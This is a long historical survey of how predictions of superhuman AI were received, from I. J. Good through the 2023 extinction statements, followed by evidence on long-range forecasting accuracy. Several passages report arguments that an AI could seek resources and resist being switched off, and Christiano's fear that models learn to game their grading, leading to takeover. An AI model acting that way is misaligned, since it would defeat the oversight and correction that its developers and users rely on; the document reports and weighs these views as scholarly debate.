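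Experiments have supported parts of both positions. Months before the exchange appeared, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan reported using a microscope tip to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone. This shows that stickiness does not always prevent a tool from releasing an atom. In 2016 three chemists won the Nobel Prize for designing molecular machines. One of them, Fraser Stoddart, had spoken at the same Foresight conference as Smalley in 1995. But the prize-winning machines came from conventional chemistry, and none resembled a general-purpose assembler. Researchers at IBM had first moved single atoms into position in 1989, when they spelled out the company's name. Jones wrote in 2011 that scientists had found it hard to build on that success, and that the technique still had negligible practical use.

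Slow progress is weaker evidence against Drexler's narrower claim that physics permits assemblers than against predictions that they would arrive soon, partly because the exclusion left little public money for people who wanted to try building them.

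## How AI researchers have received predictions of superhuman AI since 1965

Chemists could treat Drexler as an outsider, but AI researchers found it harder to do this with people who predicted superhuman machines, because some of the boldest predictions came from the founders of their own field. In 2009 a panel of leading researchers advised telling the public that the futurists' scenarios were unlikely. By 2023 several of the most eminent researchers were issuing warnings themselves, so critics could no longer object that the warnings came from outsiders.

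### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in an academic series. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

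Good's predicted date was wrong, but his argument about self-improvement depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, not on the date. If the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, and each later gain is half the one before, progress levels off at about 21% above the starting point. If every generation is 10% better than the last, progress never levels off. Good had no data on which case was more realistic.

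I. J. Good's 1965 prediction of superhuman AI did not stand out much at the time. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that year that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, traces this habit of bold prediction to the field's vague core concepts and to the rewards for exploiting excitement about AI. When the promised machines did not appear, funders cut their support, first in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, argues that memories of these "AI winters" made researchers in symbolic AI, who programmed computers with explicit rules, wary of dramatic claims.

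The best-known predictions then came from people at the edge of the field or outside it. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because enthusiasts had already been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years. He repeated the dates at a conference on applications of AI (Vinge 2010, *The Technological Singularity*). The inventor Ray Kurzweil chose 2045 for the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence transforms civilisation. According to Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*, he traced the exponential growth of computing power back to the relays that preceded transistors, and projected it forward to the point where computers would outperform all human brains combined. RAND's automation panel had also seen this trend, which was real, but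 its predictions about machine intelligence were still wrong.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

Kurzweil's books attracted enough attention that the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, responded. Its president, Eric Horvitz, convened a panel of prominent researchers to address the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about the long-term future.

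Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They attributed the "radical views" to futurists and science fiction authors. One group on the panel suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable, then turning attention to nearer problems. Another group discussed these, including privacy and criminal uses of AI.

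This was what Gieryn called boundary work, separating scientists from storytellers. But the interim report did not explain why the radical outcomes were unlikely, and it gave no probabilities or count of members' views. Some panellists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and understand how likely it was, which is hard to reconcile with assuring the public that it was unlikely. David McAllester, who chaired the group that had discussed loss of control, later wrote that many members had supported the wording, though he thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an AI "chain reaction" within a few decades.

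The panel met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, told reporters that scientists should engage the public before positions harden, as happened with genetically modified food, according to the Deccan Herald's *Oversmart robots have scientists worried*. Horvitz and Bart Selman stressed that the biologists had faced sudden advances, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

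About five years later, in the talk *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. Selman said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. This success came from neural networks, which learn from examples and which many researchers had abandoned. Selman acknowledged that the field had not anticipated it. The panel's members knew the methods of 2009 very well, but that knowledge turned out to be a poor guide to the next decade.

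The panel also led to a longer project at Stanford (Horvitz, 2014, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*). In 2016 the project's first report, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". This was a weaker claim than the scepticism of 2009 because it covered only imminent threats.

### *Superintelligence* and the demand for real experts

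The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that it could usually pursue its goal better if it had more resources and people couldn't switch it off. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals could therefore be disastrous. Bostrom wanted work on preventing this to start early because it might take decades. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates all voiced concern within months.

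Sceptics such as Ramez Naam, in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), replied that none of the three was an AI researcher. Naam also quoted researchers who were not worried. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* that critics kept changing whose support they demanded. In 2007 people had told him to come back when anyone but internet cranks believed in the risk, and once famous people did, they asked for specialists. He listed more than ten, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. The list disproved the claim that no real expert took the matter seriously, but it could not show how common the view was, because Alexander had picked the names and some of them, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, welcomed the prospect of machines surpassing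 people.

A 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called research on making AI robust and beneficial important and timely. The letter avoided the dispute over dates, and a researcher could agree with it without believing any forecast. According to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), a long list of recognised AI experts signed it.

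Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had sat on the 2009 panel, tried to measure expert opinion in 2016. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI sent one question to 193 of its fellows, asking when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence", and 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported that 92.5% considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. He concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. He also printed respondents' comments, one of which, quoted by BioEdge, called Bostrom "a professional scare monger".

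Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked respondents whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell had answered that it was "more than 25 years" away, yet he was worried. Etzioni could equally have reported that 75% expected superintelligence to arrive. Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers about the danger, and that more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or catastrophic outcome.

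Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's question, but their own evidence was weak. Only 29 of the 100 researchers answered Bostrom's survey, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. Etzioni apologised for quoting a fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that scientists should assess AI risk with data. Neither survey supplied good data on the risk itself. A year later, *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) included superintelligence among topics for university teaching, and described the singularity as a problem that probably has a low probability but extremely high stakes.

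### Biological anchors, a forecast built for inspection

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a draft report online called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. It estimated when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report came with a quantitative model, so critics could examine its assumptions one by one, change any they disagreed with, and see how the estimated date changed.

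Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used comparisons with biology, which she called "anchors". If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in a person's first thirty years, or roughly 10⁹ seconds. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. Four other anchors, based on how much training a neural network would need if it were about the size of the brain or the genome, mostly fell in between. She gave each anchor a weight and assigned a 10% probability to all six being too low.

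She then projected how much a developer would spend on one training run, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how far better algorithms would reduce the amount required. If *M* is the money, *H* the operations per dollar and *R* the operations required, training becomes affordable in the first year *t* when

*M(t)* × *H(t)* ≥ *R(t)*.

Her median was about 2050.

In a simplified version of her model, spending doubles every two years, operations per dollar double every two and a half years, and the computation required halves every two and a half years, all close to her assumptions. The combined rate is 1.3 doublings a year, so raising the initial requirement a thousandfold delays the date by nearly eight years. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the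 delay is only about four years, and every forecast date is earlier.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could destroy humanity, attacked the method in 2021. He argued that the brain and an AI use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about one from the other, and noted that Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the anchors mainly to set rough bounds on the date. That use is reasonable, but the bounds span 17 powers of ten, so the forecast depends mostly on the weights, which came from Cotra's judgment. Others objected that computing power might not be enough without new ideas or suitable data.

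Cotra's report improved the debate, whether or not its forecast was accurate, because critics could say which input was wrong and by how much. Nobody could do that with the AAAI panel's scepticism. In 2022, Cotra used the same framework when she moved her median forecast to 2040, so readers could see which of her assumptions had changed.

### The 2023 letters and the charge of distraction

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought these arguments to a much larger audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, asking in a public letter whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.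 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reproduces the statement. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The statement gave no date, probability or mechanism, so people with very different expectations could sign it. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, presented it as the view of the experts, which concealed deep divisions among them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement's warning to the European Parliament that September. The statement had gained legitimacy with politicians within a few months, although it made no claim that events could test.

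Some real experts were now clearly worried, but others of similar standing disagreed, so readers could not use credentials to decide whom to believe. Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, called the warnings "preposterously ridiculous" in an article that The Living Library republished. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

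Critics therefore began to object to the effects of the predictions rather than to the people making them. In June 2023, the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of extinction served technology companies, made AI sound like a weapon that nations must race to build, and distracted regulators from present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Nordmann had made a similar complaint about nanotechnology. Talk of extinction may well have these effects, but they are not evidence of how likely extinction is.

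In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price gave the standard reply that even an unlikely disaster deserves attention if it would be bad enough. Price had helped found a Cambridge centre for studying such risks. As with grey goo, his argument could justify studying the danger without settling how much attention to take from other problems, which was the concern raised in *Nature*.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one text from each of three camps: a warning from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen for developing technology as fast as possible, and a statement of principles from critics of AI's present harms. Andreessen treated caution as irrational. With only one text per camp, the comparison illustrates the range of views but cannot show how many people hold each one.

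### *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays of about 165 pages. He called AGI, by which he meant AI that could do the work of an AI researcher, "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He estimated that computing power and algorithms were each improving about threefold a year, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year and 10,000-fold over four years. He compared OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a clever high-school student, and expected another jump of that size by 2027. He argued that hundreds of millions of copies could then automate AI research and bring superintelligence soon afterwards.

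The computing trends Aschenbrenner cited were measurable, and he discussed electricity, chips and investment at length. His comparison of AI models to students was much weaker, because GPT-4 could pass difficult examinations and still fail at tasks a child can manage. No single scale put it at a student's level, and nothing guaranteed that another 10,000-fold increase would produce a researcher. Aschenbrenner also argued mainly for one path, whereas Cotra had spread her uncertainty across several anchors.

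In 2009, a panel of established scientists had corrected excitable outsiders. Aschenbrenner instead wrote that conventional experts did not understand what was coming, and that perhaps a few hundred people did, most of them in San Francisco and its AI companies. Inside knowledge can be an advantage, but readers outside the companies had no way to check it. He soon started an investment fund based on his views, which showed that he believed them and gave him a financial interest in others believing them. *AI 2027*, whose lead author, like Aschenbrenner, had worked at OpenAI, appeared ten months after his essay.

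### Who speaks for the future of AI

Sociologists have studied how such predictions gain authority. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) compiled a chronology of press statements from 2014 to 2018 in which prominent people called AI an existential threat, and traced the statements' influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls these people "expanding experts" because they extended authority earned in physics or business to a subject they knew less well. Galanos also found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate.

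Alexander's list shows that some AI researchers had been raising the same concern, so Galanos's finding may reflect whom journalists and officials listened to more than who was worried. A chronology also cannot establish that the statements changed policy, since officials might have taken up the subject anyway as AI improved. The diagnosis fits less well after 2023, because Hinton and Bengio were experts in the technology. Galanos's later talk discusses Hinton's influence as a commentator on existential risk.

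*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) is a close reading of two essays by AI company leaders from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by OpenAI's Sam Altman and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Barkett finds a "self-exemption move" in both essays, in which the writer disclaims prophecy and then prophesies. Amodei criticised AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then suggested that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years and perhaps double the human lifespan. Altman allowed that the story would not be entirely positive, and in the same sentence called the upside "tremendous".

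Barkett anticipates the objection that this is ordinary hedging, and proposes a good test of whether it is, which is to check whether the caveats narrow the claims that follow. The case against Altman is stronger by that test than the case against Amodei. Amodei listed five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of experiments and the need for data, and used them to explain why progress would not be instantaneous. Barkett thinks these limits mostly make the optimism look calculated, but they could do that and still be sound. Barkett also concludes that the shared pattern comes partly from the position both companies occupy. Two essays are too few to establish this without a comparison to essays by other groups, such as academics or government scientists. As Barkett acknowledges, the method also cannot show whether readers were persuaded.

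### A verdict on 81 papers

To judge the academic literature on AI and existential risk, Bareis and colleagues searched two large databases of scholarly journals, Scopus and Web of Science, in September 2024 for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 records, or 188 after removing duplicates. They cut these to 110 by reading the abstracts, then to 81 by reading the full articles. At least two of the three authors read each article.

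Bareis and colleagues found much unsupported speculation. Many papers treated AI as a rival to humans, and a considerable share linked loss of control to consciousness or similar mental states without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Authors seldom defined AGI clearly, yet often put numbers on its arrival or its dangers. Almost none discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics on which AI depends. One exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that physical limits and falling research productivity made runaway growth in machine intelligence unlikely. Bareis and colleagues concluded that most of these futures were "wishful worries" and that policymakers should not prioritize them.

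Bareis and colleagues chose the two databases because they expected the strict indexing rules to guarantee rigorous argument. But AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences and as preprints, and the most influential forecasts have appeared as books, online reports and essays. The search therefore excluded *Superintelligence*, Cotra's report and *Situational Awareness* before anyone had judged their arguments. It also excluded much technical work on controlling AI that discussed "alignment" or "oversight" instead of extinction. These exclusions affected the results. Bareis and colleagues complain that the literature ignores material constraints, yet Cotra built her model on hardware prices and budgets, and Aschenbrenner wrote at length about power supplies.

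The choice is defensible because politicians treat extinction as a scientific concern, so it is fair to ask how well the concern holds up in scientific journals. People who want the authority of science can hardly object when others look for their arguments in peer-reviewed work. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critics of existential risk seem to publish elsewhere, so the filter removed opponents as well as believers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also observes that this criticism gets much more attention in the media than in academic work.

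Defenders of the forecasts can answer that weak papers do not refute strong ones, and that a fair review would start with the best arguments wherever they appeared. The review's own findings support this answer, because it used indexing as a sign of rigour, and if 81 indexed papers contain so much unsupported speculation, indexing does not guarantee rigour. The review is good evidence that journals have published poor work on this subject, but it does little to settle whether the danger is real.

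In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the boundaries of a discipline influence whom governments consult as experts. They would count all research on reducing harm from AI as safety research, including work on bias and privacy. This definition would at least stop each side from excluding the other's work from the field.

### What 4,260 researchers said

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026). The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

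| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The team concluded that only 3% of researchers prioritise existential risk, despite its prominence in the media and in policy. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, cautioned in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this figure was incomplete, because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Adding the answers on alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment raises the total to at most 10.4%.

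Researchers were asked to name their greatest worry, not to estimate how likely a disaster is. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction might still worry most about misuse, which is already happening. The 3% is therefore compatible with a 2023 survey, cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. O'Donovan and colleagues object that that survey treated researchers as if they had special access to the future, and that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. Those are good reasons not to read the 38% as a measure of danger, but the 3% does not measure danger either.

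The sample has limits too. The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the number who started the survey, but the team analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. More than three-quarters worked in universities or research organisations, while companies were building the most advanced systems. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (about 5%, compared with 1% of those who did not). Just over half of all respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, though the team did not define the term.

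In November 2026, Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI with human feedback, had told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. At the same event, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

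The London survey suggests that these fears were not typical of AI researchers in mid-2024. It cannot show what researchers thought by late 2026, after two more years of rapid progress, or whether Christiano and Hinton are right. Their eminence does not settle that question either, because nobody has the record of successful predictions about superhuman AI that Helmer and Rescher would have required. Christiano's three years will end in late 2029, but he gave no probability, so he would not be proved wrong if his fears had not come true by then. Researchers can test his claim about gamed grading much sooner, by checking whether models that score well on a task have actually done it.

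## What tournaments and expert surveys show about forecasting accuracy, 1984–2026

Helmer and Rescher argued in 1959 that an expert's forecasts count as evidence only if the expert has a record of successful predictions. Hardly anyone kept such records for experts on politics until the psychologist Philip Tetlock began doing so in the mid-1980s. Researchers have since applied his methods to AI.

### Tetlock's experts

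Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, traces Tetlock's research on expert forecasts to the Cold War. Highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how it was going, which made Tetlock wonder what the word "expert" meant. He asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics to give probabilities for future events. A typical question was whether a country's economic growth over the next five years would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Because the possible answers covered every outcome without overlapping, a random guess would be right a third of the time, and Tetlock could compare the experts with that rate.

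Tetlock published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. The book found that specialists did better than chance but struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, or a simple rule that things will change as often as they have in the past. A Long Now Foundation summary of the book gives the popular reading, that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp". Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject this reading in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

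Most of these forecasts looked one to five years ahead, and accuracy fell the further ahead they looked. Tetlock once wrote that there was no evidence that forecasters could predict "anything ten years out beyond the excruciatingly obvious". The evidence was missing mainly because almost nobody had looked for it. When the book appeared, only a few of his ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones had.

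### Superforecasters

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting tournament between university teams. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. Each year it named roughly the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters. If they had only been lucky, their scores would probably have fallen towards the average the next year. They mostly kept their lead, which is the best evidence that forecasting is a skill.

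According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project's best forecasters were more intelligent, more open-minded and more knowledgeable about politics than the other volunteers. They also spent longer on each question and revised their forecasts more often. Training in probability and working in teams also improved accuracy.

However, most of the project's questions closed within one to six months. Superforecasters have the tested record that Helmer and Rescher wanted, but only for events less than a year away.

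Prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, provide far more data. *The knowability of the future* examines about a million contracts whose outcomes are known, over periods from hours to years, and finds them well calibrated. The sample cannot include questions about 2040, because those outcomes are not yet known. Contracts on a small subject such as AI could also be poorly calibrated even if the sample as a whole is well calibrated.

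### Why long-range forecasts rarely get a score

Luke Muehlhauser, who had rescored Kahn and Wiener's list of innovations, looked for studies that had checked large numbers of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reported that he could learn little of value from these studies.

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study predicted "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases, which could mean a single universal vaccine or wide use of several ordinary ones. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would be 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked, and it was too high. But even a precise forecast may be hard to verify. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, and the follow-up study that Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources with different figures,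 one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

The exercises also had design problems. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so a record of 50% correct could reflect good calibration, if they were 50% sure of each forecast, or overconfidence, if they were 90% sure. Nobody had compared the forecasts with those of ordinary educated people or with extrapolations of existing trends, so it was unclear how hard the questions were. Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people behind the most prominent studies never checked the forecasts against what happened. Where one method seemed to beat another, no experiment had isolated the reason.

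He thought Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these faults, but it offered almost no scored long-range forecasts at the time.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. Some of these forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists in each subject with the other participants and with a rule that always predicts no change. The table gives the average Brier score for each, where lower is better.

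| Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Most countries neither built a bomb nor lost territory, so all these scores are much better than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets for always saying 50%. The comparison within each subject matters more. On nuclear weapons, specialists remained more accurate than the other participants for 25 years. Over that period, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, while the other participants gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists had no advantage at any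 time horizon, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons.

This is real but limited evidence of long-range skill. Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, changed status, and the researchers had picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Participants spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues call the evidence base wobbly and hope it will prompt better studies.

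They also checked how far the ranking depended on luck. It held when they assumed that Iran had acquired the bomb, and even when they assumed an arms race across the Middle East, but not when they assumed a nuclear war. In 1997 the weapons specialists had put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others at 13%. The specialists scored better because nobody used the weapons, but would have scored worse if there had been a nuclear war by 2007.

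For rare disasters, Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend the logarithmic score, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. As with the Brier score, lower is better. If a disaster strikes, a forecaster who gave it 5% gets a Brier score of 0.90, and one who gave it 0.1% gets only a slightly worse 1.00, even though the second forecast was far worse. Their logarithmic scores are 3.0 and 6.9.

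### Predictions and surveys about AI

Few people collected AI forecasts systematically until recently. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some made as early as the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which is near enough to excite people but too far off to be tested soon. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

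Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed. This became their most quoted finding, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, later traced it to a misread spreadsheet, and they agreed. The clustering of predictions at 15 to 25 years is still interesting as history. It is weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general believed, because someone who thought human-level AI was centuries away had little reason to publish a date.

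Surveys avoid that bias by asking everyone the same question. AI Impacts has run several large surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences, including the 2023 survey that O'Donovan and colleagues criticised. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047 in that survey, down from 2060 a year earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which gave researchers good reason to change their forecasts, but a 13-year shift after one year's news shows that the 2060 estimate was not firm.

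The 2023 survey also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for machines that can do every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. RAND's review explains the gap by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but the questionnaire told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Researchers seem to have pictured different things when asked about tasks and about jobs. Even with a single definition, asking the question differently can move the median by 10 to 15 years, about as much as it moved over the year in which ChatGPT came out.

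One of these survey forecasts has already proved badly wrong. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carried a $1 million award. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. The respondents knew the technology, but few of them are likely to have had any practice predicting when it would reach a given milestone.

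### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, asked superforecasters and subject experts the same questions. The 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters, made forecasts about climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and AI, some as far ahead as 2100. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages over four months. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

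Few participants changed their minds. At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert still put it at 3%.

By September 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions. Three concern benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. The fourth concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for top school students, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

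| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Since AI did reach the gold standard, the superforecasters' Brier score on the Olympiad question is

(0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95,

close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' 8.6% gives (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84. On the logarithmic scale the scores are 3.8 and 2.5, which shows the experts' advantage more clearly, since they had thought the event nearly four times as likely.

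One miss like this is weak evidence of poor calibration, because when a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 of them still happens. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, though not as strong as if the questions were unrelated.

Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. AI and climate experts both expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which turned out to be right for AI but wrong for hydrogen. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual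 amount was 0.01 million.

In this tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The superforecasters had qualified as such on political questions that close within months, where the best guess is often that nothing dramatic will happen. The habit of expecting little change may have made their AI forecasts less accurate, though nobody has tested this directly. Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups, because the median of all participants was much more accurate than a typical individual.

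The organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust. They found essentially no relationship between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and how much risk they saw by 2100. Short-run skill may be irrelevant to such long-run questions. But luck plays a large part in a ranking based on 38 linked results, and it could have hidden a real relationship.

More forecasts can be checked in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

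### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now surveys a standing group instead of relying on occasional tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Because the same people answer repeatedly, researchers can track how individuals change their minds, which they could not do with a new sample each time. Among those who answered the same question in summer 2025 and spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters came to expect AI to matter more by 2040, and the superforecasters' views shifted about twice as much.

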